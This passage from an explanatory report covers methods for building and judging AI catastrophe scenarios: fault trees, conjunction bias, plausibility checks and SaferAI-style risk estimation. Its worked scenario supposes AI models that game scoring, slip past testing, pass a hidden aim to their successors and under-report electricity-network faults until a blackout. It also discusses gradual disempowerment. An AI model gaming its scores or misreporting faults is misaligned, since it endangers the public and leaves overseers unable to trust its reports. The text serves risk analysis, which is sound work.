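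An author can include such findings in the trees. The question "Does the developer stop?" becomes "Does the developer stop in time?", and slow approval becomes one of the causes in the fault tree below it. The more serious problem is that both kinds of tree contain only the failures somebody thought of. Jackson and colleagues point out that this method works better for reactors, whose failures engineers can mostly specify in advance, than for AI systems that people use for almost anything.

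### The automated-research scenario in full

The following version adds invented details to the six-step outline. It uses one mechanism for each step, although others are possible.

By the end of 2028, AI agents design and run experiments that use more than half of a leading developer's research computing power. The developer trains its models partly on how well their experiments score on automatic measures. One model comes to aim for high scores for their own sake, whether or not the research is good. Testers mostly give it tasks in which the easiest way to score well is to do the work properly, so they see nothing wrong.

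The developer then has this model write exercises for its successors and grade their answers. It gives the best grades to answers that look good on the automatic measures, and the successors learn the same aim. Staff notice that they can't reproduce some results, and monitoring software flags odd changes to the scoring code. Because a rival is about to release a new model and nobody has clear authority to halt training, managers order an investigation while the work continues.

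The developer sells one of the successors to companies that run electricity networks. The system keeps its reliability scores high partly by under-reporting faults. The unreported faults build up until a heatwave causes a blackout across a large region.

| Step | Actor | Precondition | Barrier that must fail | What an observer could see | Finding that would make the step unrealistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
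| Automation | The developer's managers | Agents can run long experiments with little help | Rules requiring people to approve experiments | The share of research computing that goes to agents' own experiments | Agents keep needing people to choose what to try next |
| Unintended aim | The training team | Models can raise their scores without doing good research | Scoring that is hard to cheat | Models exploiting flaws in the scoring | Models that learn to cheat on one task consistently fail to carry the habit over to others |
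| Missed by testing | The developer's testers | The aim rarely changes behaviour in tests | Behavioural tests and internal inspection, for the first model and its successors | Good test results alongside odd behaviour in ordinary use | Testers reliably find hidden aims, including ones that arose by accident |
| Inheritance | The first model, and the staff who assign its work | The model writes or grades much of its successors' training material | Independent graders, or people checking samples | The same unexplained habits in a model and its successor | Successors that such a model has graded are no more likely than others to have the aim |
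| No stop | The developer's managers | The signs are ambiguous and stopping is expensive | A named person with the power to halt training | Unresolved incident reports while training continues | The developer has repeatedly halted valuable work on similar evidence |
| Harm | The successors, and the network companies | Companies rely on the system's own reports | Independent measurements and manual control | Gaps between reported and measured faults | Routine checks catch under-reporting before faults build up |

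The harm threshold here is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, as in California's SB 53 definition of catastrophic risk from advanced AI. A large blackout could pass it, but the threshold is far below the several million deaths in Chin's definition. To reach that number, the scenario would need at least one more step, explaining why network companies elsewhere kept using the system after the first blackout or why they could no longer remove it.

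Researchers can already study some of the conditions in the table. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores several factors in a model's behaviour and multiplies them into a combined score. In contained simulations of long tasks, this score had a correlation of 0.57 with the risk of losing control. Multiplication suits a chain of necessary conditions because one factor close to zero makes the whole score close to zero. But a moderate correlation in simulations doesn't establish how well the score would predict events at a real developer.

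The inheritance step probably needs the most defence, and Carlucci and colleagues describe a second way it could happen. They used public documents to model a typical developer. Its agents write code and explanations, employees submit them, and the agents later read the resulting codebase as context for new tasks. Over months, the company's tests and documentation come to reflect the agents' judgement. If the agents have a systematic bias, it ends up in the tests that should catch it, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

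Carlucci and colleagues also found support for the step in which nobody stops. The public documents identify someone who can expand the use of a model inside the company, but nobody who can restrict it, and they don't say who can pause it. Monitoring mostly happens after an agent has finished a session, so a reviewer may approve its code before the warning arrives. These findings come from published documents, and a developer may have given someone the authority without saying so. The researchers didn't have the internal data to confirm that any of the patterns occur.

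They discarded an early idea, in which information leaks out of the company as a side effect of agents' work, because the safeguards they had assumed made it unrealistic. Scenario authors should be willing to drop their own steps for the same reason. For example, if network companies already measure faults independently, the author has to remove the blackout and either find another route to harm or let the scenario end with only embarrassment for the developer.

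### How finely to divide the steps

Murray and colleagues keep dividing a step until an expert could estimate each part and the parts cover the different ways AI affects the step. The step "the aim passes to successors" is easier to judge as two questions: how much of the successors' training the first model influences, and how often successors trained that way pick up the first model's aims. An expert would answer the first from the developer's records, and an experiment could help with the second.

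Their other rules are about when to leave steps out or stop dividing them:

- **Leave out anything the outcome doesn't need.** The rival's new model makes the story easier to follow, but managers might carry on for other reasons, so it isn't one of the six steps.
- **Don't count the same failure twice.** If the developer's tests miss the aim in the first model, the same tests will probably miss it in the successors. Treating these as two separate lucky breaks for the aim would make the scenario seem less likely than it is, so the table puts both under one step.
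- **Avoid steps whose outcome sends the story down different paths.** A successor that the developer sells and one that it only uses internally could both cause harm, but by different routes. They belong in separate scenarios.
- **Stop when further division adds more error than it removes.** Nobody knows which training examples would pass on an aim or how a successor would store it. Dividing the inheritance step that far would force experts to guess about the mechanism.

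If a scenario has too little detail, an expert assessing it has to weigh many things at once and may forget some. A developer also can't tell which safeguard would help most or which experiment would settle a disagreement. For example, "a misaligned AI causes a blackout" is easy to remember, but it doesn't include any steps that an electricity network company could check.

Too much detail causes less obvious problems. Experts can often judge whether a skilled attacker would get into a network without listing every method, and a model that lists three methods will miss any others. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms. One might estimate how often a model grades its successors, while another estimates how well aims spread through shared code. Multiplying their answers produces a number that describes neither route. Splitting a step into parts can also lower the total estimate by itself.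 An expert who gives a whole step a 90% chance might also give 90% to each of three parts when asked about them separately, which implies only 73% for the step.

Murray and colleagues tested their rules mainly on cyberattacks, where analysts have incident records and a standard list of the stages of an attack. Carlucci and colleagues note that no such list exists for loss of control. Many of the 22 experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that more detail is worthwhile when data are poor, because the added detail can make results look more accurate than they are. For the automated-research scenario, these points suggest staying close to six steps and dividing a step only when someone can measure its parts.

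### The chain as a graph

Carpenter and colleagues define a catastrophe narrative as a directed graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is an event, and each arrow consists of an event *θ*₁, a later event *θ*₂, an actor *γ* and an action *a*. The actor can be a person, a machine or nature. Each event has a context, with details such as the time and place.

In the automated-research scenario, *θ*₁ could be "the developer puts the first model to work" and *θ*₂ could be "the developer trains a successor". The actor *γ* is the first model, and the action *a* is grading the successor's answers. Writing the story this way forces the author to say who or what connects each event to the next. One rule is that the actor on an arrow must take part in both events, so a story can't go from "a model has a harmful aim" to "the power fails" unless something present at the first event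 is also present at the second.

Carpenter and colleagues use the same notation for their counterfactual condition, that a different earlier action would have averted the catastrophe. Let *ρ*(*θ*) be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let *θ*\* be the catastrophe. The condition has two parts:

1. For some earlier action *a* by a person or a machine, *ρ*(*θ*\*) = 1 if and only if the actor takes that action.
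2. The actor could have taken some other action *ã*, in which case *ρ*(*θ*\*) = 0.

The automated-research scenario has several points where someone could have acted to prevent the harm. The developer could have had people grade the successors, or managers could have halted training when they couldn't reproduce the results. A story in which an asteroid destroys the data centres and nobody could have done anything about it would fail this condition, even if its physics were accurate.

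The condition is most useful when it is not met. Suppose a rival developer's system has the same flaw and would cause the same blackout a month later. Halting training at the first developer would only delay the harm, so the author has to look for an action that covers both companies, such as a testing standard that network operators require from every supplier. In a fault tree, preventing a failure likewise means breaking every one of its minimal cut sets.

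However, the condition can be met even if the actor couldn't have known what to do. Almost any disaster looks preventable in hindsight, so a scenario is more useful to a decision-maker if it also states what each actor knew at the time. The developer's managers had evidence of irreproducible results and altered scoring code, whereas the staff who first asked the model to grade its successors had only good test results.

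### Harms that build up without a single chain

The rules for these graphs also prevent an event from leading back to itself, and some catastrophes may depend on such loops. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a future in which AI causes several harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and concentrated wealth. Together, these harms do much more damage than they would separately, enough to cause an existential catastrophe.

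Bales's main argument is that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with others. Inequality can lead to unrest and a weaker state. Frequent attacks and accidents can leave institutions with little spare capacity, as Covid did to British health services. Rich people can protect themselves from many of the effects, so they have less reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is. A small group might then gain lasting control, people might hand most decisions to competing AI systems, or society might fail to stop a takeover that it would have stopped if it were healthier.

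An event tree for this is hard to draw because there is no obvious initiating event. Removing the disinformation would help, but the other harms would continue. Chin had the same difficulty with his outlines. He wrote that war resulting from an AI race "could be triggered by any event".

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could permanently lose their influence without any coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power. As AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, all three depend less on people and have less incentive to serve them. Pressure on one spreads to the others. The paper concludes that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent this. If this is right, a developer could remove every unintended aim from its AI systems and still contribute to a catastrophe.

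A scenario writer can model feedback loops. In Bales's example, disinformation disrupts society, which raises unemployment, which leaves people alienated and more open to disinformation. If each trip around the loop adds *g* times the harm added by the previous trip, an initial harm of 1 leads to a total of 1 + *g* + *g*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *g*) when *g* is below 1. The total is twice the original harm if *g* is 0.5 and ten times the original if *g* is 0.9. If *g* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

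An author can also turn the loop into a chain by giving each event a date, so that disinformation in 2028 leads to unemployment in 2029 and more disinformation in 2030. Jackson and colleagues agree that this is technically feasible, but warn that it adds many more quantities to estimate. Six harms that can all affect one another have 30 possible influences between them, and letting each influence change every year for ten years requires 300 estimates. Small errors in these estimates can also change the results greatly. In the loop above, an expert who estimates 0.8 when the true value is 0.9 will underestimate the total harm by half. Nobody can currently measure how much disinformation raises unemployment anywhere near that precisely.

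The reply works better for a stock, meaning a quantity that builds up or runs down over time. Suppose a developer's agents submit 1,000 code changes a month, which is as many as its staff can review carefully. If submissions grow by 10% a month and the number of reviewers stays the same, after a year the agents will submit about 3,100 changes a month and staff will be able to review only a third of them carefully, even though no safeguard failed on any particular day. An author can still include this in a chain of events by choosing a threshold, such as the first month when staff can carefully review less than half of the changes, and explaining why it matters.

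*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) applies the same idea to a single user. In its scenario, an AI system that can only give advice gains influence as the user stops second-guessing it. A check before launch might show that no single answer can do much harm, but that finding goes out of date as the user's trust grows. The scenario's author would therefore need to track trust over months of use.

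A model of loops can still mislead if it includes only those that make things worse. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh in a similar scenario, depict a society sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. Workers might strike, voters might demand restrictions, and conflict might begin early because people expect advanced AI to arrive. Bales acknowledges that harms can also offset each other, for instance if a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation, but he leaves such cases out to explore how things could go badly wrong.

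Jedlička is right that a scenario needs to include these reactions, but they don't show that society would be safe. Opposition can come too late or turn into the kind of unrest that Bales worries about. Kulveit and colleagues also give a reason to expect opposition to weaken, since AI could give states enough influence over culture to make it harder for people to organise. An author who thinks opposition would fail should explain why, just as the automated-research scenario needs an explanation of why testing fails.

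Gradual scenarios can also end suddenly. Chin compares them to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered in less than half an hour, temporarily wiping out almost $1 trillion. Traders had spent years before the crash handing decisions to fast algorithms. Authors can write a scenario of this kind in two parts, using a model of stocks and feedback loops for the slow build-up and an event tree for the crisis. The comparison is weaker for permanent harm, because the market recovered.

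Even a good model of the build-up may fail the counterfactual condition. If thousands of companies each replace some of their staff with AI, no single company could have prevented the outcome by acting differently. A law or agreement that changed what all of them did might have prevented it. But Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. An author can still write the scenario to work out which quantities to watch, such as the share of important decisions that people could realistically take back.

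## Judging whether a scenario is plausible

The details that make a scenario testable also make it harder to judge whether the scenario deserves further work. "AI causes a major blackout by 2035" could come true in many ways. The automated-research scenario comes true only if the blackout follows from under-reported faults, happens during a heatwave, and results from an aim the system picked up from an earlier model. Each detail gives a critic something to check. Adding a detail can't make the story more likely to come true as told, and usually makes it less likely, yet people often find the detailed version easier to believe.

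### How detail makes a story more believable

Two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is on its own (P(A and B) ≤ P(B)), because every case in which both happen is also a case in which B happens. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called breaking this rule the conjunction fallacy and found that people do it very often.

Their best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared a lot about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is also an active feminist. The second can't be more likely, but 85% chose it. They then tried to make the mistake easier to see. When they changed the first option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of a new group still rated the second as more likely.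 When they asked which option people would bet on to win $10, 56% picked the worse bet. Even among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% got it wrong.

People who knew the subject made this mistake too. In five medical problems, practising doctors ranked an unlikely symptom together with a typical one as more likely than the unlikely symptom alone 91% of the time, on average.

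The experiment closest to scenario writing took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their estimates averaged 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. Their estimates averaged 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though relations could also be suspended without an invasion.

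According to Tversky and Kahneman, people's estimate of how likely a story is depends partly on how well it fits together, or how strongly a cause in it would lead to its effect. An invasion of Poland would probably have ended diplomatic relations, so the story felt convincing. Motives have a similar effect. Students thought it more likely that a man under investigation had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than that he had killed an employee at all. In the automated-research scenario, the rival's new model gives the managers a motive to carry on, which may make that decision seem more likely.

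Not everyone accepts that these answers are mistakes. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* points out that participants don't know what Linda is like now, while the people asking the question might. This could excuse some answers about a stranger, but it is a weak defence of forecasts about public events. A different defence of the forecasters is that no individual gave contradictory answers, because separate groups answered the two questions. The experiment shows that the two averages are inconsistent, but not which one was wrong. It may have been the lower one, since people asked only about diplomatic relations may not have thought of Poland, which was under martial law at the time. If so, the scenario reminded the other group of a real danger.

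An AI scenario can produce the same conflict. Suppose an expert gives a 2% chance to a major AI-caused blackout by 2035, then reads the automated-research scenario, which includes such a blackout, and gives it a 5% chance. She has to raise the first number or lower the second. Raising the first makes sense if the scenario describes a route to a blackout that she had overlooked, but not if it is merely well written. A reviewer should ask the same person for both numbers together.

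Asking for numbers of people instead of percentages can also help. In a problem about a health survey, 65% of students estimated that the percentage of men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack was higher than the percentage who had had a heart attack. When the question asked how many men out of 100 were in each group, only 25% made this mistake. The figure fell to 11% when students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. A reviewer could ask, "Out of 100 developers in this position, how many would miss the aim in testing, and how many would both miss it and ignore the later warning signs?" This might work less well for AI, because 100 such developers are harder to picture than 100 men.

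Scenarios can also make people underestimate risk. Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging probability through scenarios favours outcomes that need a series of likely steps over outcomes that could happen in many unlikely ways. A reader might therefore overestimate the one route to catastrophe that a scenario describes and underestimate the combined risk from dozens of routes that nobody has written down. The same bias makes reassuring stories seem more likely than they are. A plan in which testers find the AI's aim, managers halt work and a regulator enforces the pause may sound solid, but it can fail at any of these steps.

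### Whether imagining an event makes it seem more likely

A vivid scenario might change people's estimates of how likely an event is even if it gives them no new reasons. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record.

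Carroll also asked some of the students to explain the event they had imagined, but this made no further difference. If the same is true of AI scenarios, a good description could influence readers even when the causal explanation is weak.

Bø and Wolff (2020), in *I Can See Clearly Now*, found no effect of imagination on perceived risk. They asked half of 170 psychology students in Norway to imagine personally experiencing the effects of climate change, such as driving onto a flooded road, and the other half to think about the same changes in general terms. However, the students rated how risky the events would be if they happened, not how likely they were. The first group's thoughts were also only slightly more vivid (5.5 compared with 5.2 on a seven-point scale). Both groups rated the risk of climate change itself at about 6.5 out of 7, which left little room for an increase.

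We can't work out from these studies how much to subtract from an estimate someone made after reading a vivid scenario. An easy precaution is to collect estimates before and after people read the scenario, and to ask anyone whose estimate changed which fact changed their mind.

### The dispute over probability

Scenario planners disagree about whether to use probabilities. Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde explain in *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability* that Shell avoided them in the 1970s and 1980s on the grounds that probabilities assume a complete list of possible outcomes. If a planner gives four scenarios probabilities that add up to 100%, nothing is left for futures that nobody imagined. Other schools require probabilities. Cross-impact analysis, for example, depends on experts' estimates of how each event would change the chances of the others.

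Shell's objection is a good reason not to divide 100% among a handful of AI scenarios, but it has less force against giving a probability for one clearly defined event. AI either will or won't cause harm above a stated threshold by 2035, and those two outcomes cover every possibility even if nobody can name all the ways the harm could happen. Planners can also add a category for everything they haven't thought of, as Kaplan and Garrick suggested in 1981. Derbyshire and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper on surprises that planners can still be surprised by what turns out to be in that category, but it does leave some probability for scenarios that aren't listed.

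A second objection comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead. Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde illustrate a related problem with a woman who is invited to bet on two tennis matches. She knows both players in the first match well and considers them equally good, but she has never heard of either player in the second. She might give each player a 50% chance in both matches, even though she has far more evidence about the first. They propose that planners rank uncertainties by the amount of relevant evidence, which Keynes called evidential weight, and treat those with the least evidence as the most uncertain.

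Two probability estimates in an AI scenario can be identical even when one has much more evidence behind it. A developer's testers might estimate a 50% chance of missing a model's hidden aim because they missed 50 of 100 aims that colleagues had planted. An expert might also give a 50% chance that the model's successors would inherit the aim, but only because nobody has studied the question. One more test should barely change the first estimate, while a single good experiment could change the second a lot. A developer that saw only the two numbers wouldn't know which question to study next.

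Some scholars think planners can use both plausibility and probability, and look for ways to combine them. One sensible way is to use plausibility to choose which scenarios to analyse, then estimate the probability of each step and record how much evidence supports each estimate. People who think a step is too uncertain for a number can say so without rejecting the whole scenario.

### Questions a reviewer can ask

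A reviewer who filters scenarios by plausibility needs to know what the term means, but *Understanding “plausibility”* (2019) reports that scholars don't agree on its meaning or how to apply it. The paper distinguishes between using plausibility to limit which scenarios people consider and using it to help them think about possible futures. These uses can conflict because a strict filter may remove the scenarios people would learn the most from.

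In *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013), Arnim Wiek and colleagues suggested that a scenario is plausible enough if there is sufficient evidence to consider it "occurrable", or able to happen. They developed a set of indications for judging this and illustrated them with scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. A reviewer can apply the same standard to an AI scenario by asking whether there is sufficient evidence that each step could happen.

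| Question | An example from the automated-research scenario | What this leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has it happened before? | In August 2003, operators in Ohio didn't realise that their power lines were failing, partly because their alarm software had stopped working. About 50 million people lost power. | Whether an AI system would hide faults to keep its scores high |
| Has anyone shown part of it? | In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model trained on number sequences written by another model could pick up that model's preferences, if both started from the same base model. | Whether aims would also pass on through grading, or between models with different origins |
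| Does it follow from accepted theory? | Tests reveal only how a model behaves in the situations they create, so they can miss an aim that matters only in other situations. | How often real tests would miss such an aim |
| Could it happen on the necessary scale and in time? | The system would have to be in use at enough network companies for unreported faults to affect a large region. | Whether companies would buy the system that quickly |

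A single impossible step rules out the whole chain, so a reviewer shouldn't just count the steps that pass. Inheritance still looks like the weakest step, because the experiment used a different mechanism from the scenario's. The author could change the scenario's mechanism to match the evidence, or make that step the first thing to study.

Studies that Derbyshire and colleagues review have found that people tend to judge a story's plausibility by comparing it with what they already know. A reviewer who insists on a precedent for the whole scenario will reject anything new. But precedents for the parts don't prove that the parts can combine.

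Climate scientists have a similar problem. *Assessing the plausibility of unprecedented events* (2026) examines simulated month-long heatwaves in Western Europe that would beat existing records by around 5°C. It tests them for agreement with physics, internal consistency and historical precedent. If precedent is lacking, climate scientists can still rely on well-established physics. AI researchers have no comparable theory of which aims a model will learn, so the table's second question, about partial demonstrations, matters more for AI than for heatwaves.

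### Checking that the parts fit together

Every part of a scenario can be plausible on its own while the combination makes little sense. Cross-impact balance analysis, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, is a way to check for this. Experts rate how strongly each condition promotes or hinders each other condition, typically from −3 to +3, so they don't need to estimate probabilities as in the older cross-impact analysis. For each part of the scenario, the analyst adds up the ratings and checks whether the outcome the author chose scores at least as high as the alternatives.

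Suppose an author writes a version of the automated-research scenario in which the developer stops training when warning signs appear. The ratings here are invented.

| Condition in the scenario | Effect on "the developer stops" | Effect on "the developer carries on" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A rival is close behind | −2 | +2 |
| The warning signs are ambiguous | −1 | +1 |
| A named person has the power to halt training | +2 | −2 |
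| Total | −1 | +1 |

Together, the three conditions favour carrying on, but none of them rules out stopping, so checking one pair at a time might miss the problem. The author could fix this by making the warning signs clear instead of ambiguous. If experts rate the effect of clear signs on stopping at +2, the total for stopping rises to +2, and the developer's decision fits the rest of the scenario. But the author then has to explain how the signs became so clear when the tests had found nothing, and run the same check on that explanation.

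The method requires many ratings. Six conditions with two outcomes each would need 120, since each of the 12 outcomes can affect the ten outcomes of the other conditions. A small change in one rating can also change the result. If the experts thought that giving someone the power to halt training had an effect of 3 instead of 2, the two totals in the table would both be zero, and either decision would be consistent. Because the method treats all the conditions as present at the same time, it works better for background conditions, such as competition and the law, than for the order of events in a causal chain.

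Passing the check doesn't make a scenario likely, because a false story can also be consistent. The conjunction experiments suggest that people find such a story more convincing because its parts fit together.

### The key assumptions check

Intelligence analysts use a simpler method, called a key assumptions check, to find weaknesses in an argument. They write down everything that has to be true for their conclusion to hold, including assumptions nobody has stated. For each assumption, they ask why they believe it, whether it could have been true in the past but not now, and what would make it false. They then separate the well-supported assumptions from those that hold only under certain conditions and those with no real support.

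The automated-research scenario makes several assumptions that are easy to miss. It assumes that nobody outside the developer examines the model thoroughly. If independent evaluators have full access, the author needs to explain why both they and the developer would miss the aim. It also assumes that the aim survives further training. Successors learn from a lot of material that the first model didn't write or grade, which might weaken or replace the aim.

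A scenario can still have value when one of its assumptions has no support. The author can list the assumption as an open question if researchers can test it, or remove it if the story works without it. But if the assumption is essential and contradicts what experts know, the scenario fails the review.

Reviewers should also question the assumptions behind scenarios in which nothing goes wrong. Someone who expects testing to work may be relying on results from models in which researchers deliberately planted aims, and may be assuming that managers will act on what testers find. People are less likely to question these assumptions if they already like the conclusion.

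### Asking for plausible or surprising extremes

Planners who use the standard grid method ask people for the most extreme outcomes they still consider plausible, hoping for more extreme answers than they would get by asking what is probable. Derbyshire and colleagues tested this with 264 university graduates recruited through an online platform. Each person read diagrams of what affects COVID-19 deaths in England and house prices in the United Kingdom. They saw the latest figure for each, from August 2021, and gave a high and a low estimate for a date in 2022. Depending on the group, the researchers asked for "surprising", "plausible" or "probable" values.

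For house prices, the average gap between the high and low estimates was roughly £193,000 in the "surprising" group, £91,000 in the "plausible" group and £76,000 in the "probable" group. The high estimates of the "plausible" and "probable" groups didn't differ significantly for either topic. More complicated diagrams had no clear effect. In a questionnaire afterwards, participants clearly distinguished surprise from plausibility and probability, but some had more trouble telling those two apart.

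The COVID-19 results are weaker. The "surprising" group again gave the widest ranges on average, but this depended on its members who saw the simpler diagram. Their average range was about 40,000 deaths, with a standard deviation of more than 120,000, which suggests that a few people gave enormous numbers. Among people who saw the more complicated diagram, the "plausible" group's average range was slightly wider than the "surprising" group's.

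The statistical tests also seem to have counted only differences in the predicted direction, which makes it easier to reach significance. With the usual two-sided tests, the difference between "surprising" and "plausible" ranges for COVID-19 would narrowly miss the 5% threshold, as would the difference between "plausible" and "probable" ranges for house prices. The study therefore gives good evidence that "surprising" can lead people to give more extreme answers, at least for house prices. With fewer than 100 people in each group, it could easily have missed a small difference between "plausible" and "probable", so it doesn't prove that the two words mean the same thing to people.

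The participants weren't experts, and they worked alone for about twenty minutes. AI researchers discussing their own field might react differently to the three words. Still, organisers of AI workshops can't assume that asking for "plausible" extremes will get people to think far beyond what they expect. To learn how fast automated research could become, organisers could ask participants what result would surprise them and what would have to happen to produce it.

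More extreme answers aren't necessarily better. Derbyshire and colleagues measured the width of the ranges, not their accuracy. According to later official figures, the average house price in August 2022 was about £296,000. Each group's average estimates formed a range that included this price, so the extra width made no difference. But this was only one year, and wide ranges are most useful when something unusual happens.

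A common way of scoring 90% ranges shows the trade-off between narrow and wide ranges. The score is the width of the range plus twenty times the distance by which the true value falls outside it, and a lower score is better. Suppose one expert predicts that AI will make research one to three times as fast, a range of width 2, and another predicts one to twelve times, a range of width 11. If the true speed-up is threefold or less, the first expert's score is 9 points lower. If it is twelvefold, the first expert misses by 9 and scores 182, while the second scores 11. If these are the only possibilities, the wide range has the better expected score only when the chance of a twelvefold speed-up is above 5%.

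The right instruction therefore depends on how the answers will be used. A developer checking whether its safeguards would still work under very fast progress needs extreme values, even if they are unlikely. A government deciding how much to spend also needs to know how likely those values are, and someone who has just spent an hour imagining a twelvefold speed-up may not judge that well. One solution is to have one group propose surprising outcomes and explain how they could happen, then have a second group estimate their probabilities from a short, plain description.

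## Estimating how likely each step is and how much harm follows

A scenario can be plausible and still be too unlikely, or do too little damage, to justify much spending. To judge this, risk analysts multiply three quantities:

risk = frequency of attempts × probability that the chain completes × harm if it does

The result is an average loss per year. Murray and colleagues split the frequency of deliberate attacks into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes in a year, because AI could draw in new attackers as well as speed up existing ones.

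In an invented example, 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The baseline risk is therefore an expected loss of $10 million a year. AI then increases the number of groups by 20%, the attempts per group by 50%, the success rate from 2% to 3%, and the damage per success by 20%. Together, these modest changes raise the expected loss to $32.4 million a year. The uplift is the extra $22.4 million.

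The automated-research scenario has no attacker, so the number of attempts is replaced by the number of developers that could end up in this position. It also has no baseline, since the risk wouldn't exist without AI. The calculation for a single developer might look like this, with invented probabilities.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Probability of getting this far |
| --- | --- | --- |
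| Agents do more than half of the research by the stated date | 0.8 | 80% |
| A model acquires an unintended aim | 0.3 | 24% |
| Testing misses the aim | 0.5 | 12% |
| Successors inherit it | 0.4 | 4.8% |
| The developer doesn't stop | 0.5 | 2.4% |
| The systems cause harm above the threshold | 0.2 | 0.48% |

If the harm would average $10 billion, the expected loss is $48 million. But that average could come from a 90% chance of $2 billion in damage and a 10% chance of $82 billion. The rare outcome would then account for 82% of the expected loss, and an estimate based only on the typical blackout would miss most of the risk. Murray and colleagues say their own method probably underestimates risks of this kind, because they ask experts about the average rather than the whole spread of outcomes. They recommend modelling extreme outcomes separately.

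### SaferAI's six steps

Murray and colleagues developed their method at SaferAI for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. They don't claim that it works for diffuse harms such as disruption to the labour market. It has six steps:

1. Choose a manageable set of scenarios that represents a large part of the risk.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate.
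3. Estimate each quantity without AI, using past incidents, historical rates and expert review.
4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurements of what AI systems can do.
5. Have experts estimate how each quantity would change as the indicators rise.
6. Combine everything into an estimate of total risk.

To test the third step, they gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities from one scenario to review, after replacing three with false values and rewriting the reasons to match. They raised one from 50% to 85% and another from 70% to 90%, and cut the third from 90% to 25%. The expert objected to all three false values.

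This is encouraging but weak evidence. There was only one reviewer, and he knew some values might be false. Two of his objections were mild. He called the 85% figure "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. The test would be more informative if we knew how many of the nine genuine estimates he disputed.

For the fourth step, Murray and colleagues mostly use benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for AI systems. Experiments that compare people working with and without AI would give more direct evidence, but they are expensive and go out of date as models improve. Benchmarks are cheap to repeat, though they stop being useful once the best models solve nearly all the tasks.

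The experts have to turn benchmark scores into probabilities. They look at about five tasks of increasing difficulty and, for each one, imagine a model that can reliably solve it and everything easier but usually fails at anything harder. They then estimate how likely an attacker with that model would be to complete a given step. Analysts fill in the values between these estimates, so they can use a new model's score to look up a probability without consulting the experts again.

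A similar mapping could help with the third step of the automated-research scenario. The indicator might be the share of planted aims that a developer's testers find. An expert might estimate that testers who find half of the planted aims would miss a naturally occurring one 60% of the time, and that testers who find 80% would miss one 40% of the time. For testers who find 65%, halfway between the two, the estimate would be 50%. The mapping is still the expert's guess about how planted aims relate to natural ones, and measuring the share of planted aims found more accurately wouldn't correct an error in that guess.

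### Asking experts for numbers

Murray and colleagues collect the guesses using the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for its four stages:

- **Investigate.** Each expert studies the scenario alone, makes a first set of estimates and writes down the reasons.
- **Discuss.** The organisers show the group a summary, and the experts discuss where they disagree most. Skilled forecasters question their reasoning.
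- **Estimate.** Each expert makes a second set of estimates. Nobody has to change their mind or agree with the group.
- **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second estimates.

For each quantity, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess (a three-point estimate). The expert then gives a probability, from 50% to 100%, that the true value falls between the two extremes. Letting experts choose their own level of confidence is meant to reduce the overconfidence that is common when people have to produce a range at a fixed level, such as 90%.

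For a scenario with ten quantities and five levels of AI capability, each expert has to give 50 sets of answers in each round, and one scenario can take up to a month of part-time work. To save time, Murray and colleagues don't ask how AI would change steps that succeed at least 85% of the time without it.

### Combining the estimates

The analysts turn each three-point estimate into a probability distribution, a curve showing how likely each value is. For quantities such as the number of attacks, the distribution's average is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest possible values and *m* is the most likely one. If the most likely number of attacks is 10 and the range is 4 to 100, the average is 24. Multiplying the experts' most likely values could therefore give a total that is much too low.

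A Monte Carlo simulation combines the distributions. A computer picks a random value from each one, calculates the total risk, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show how uncertain the total is, given the experts' uncertainty about each part.

We can do a small version of this by hand for the automated-research scenario. We keep the first step at 0.8 and let each of the other five be either half or one and a half times its value in the table, with equal chances. The 32 equally likely combinations give totals from 0.015% to 3.6%. The average is still 0.48%, but 26 of the 32 totals are below it, and the six highest account for 63% of it. Someone could reasonably believe the risk is probably lower than 0.48% and still use 0.48% to calculate the expected loss.

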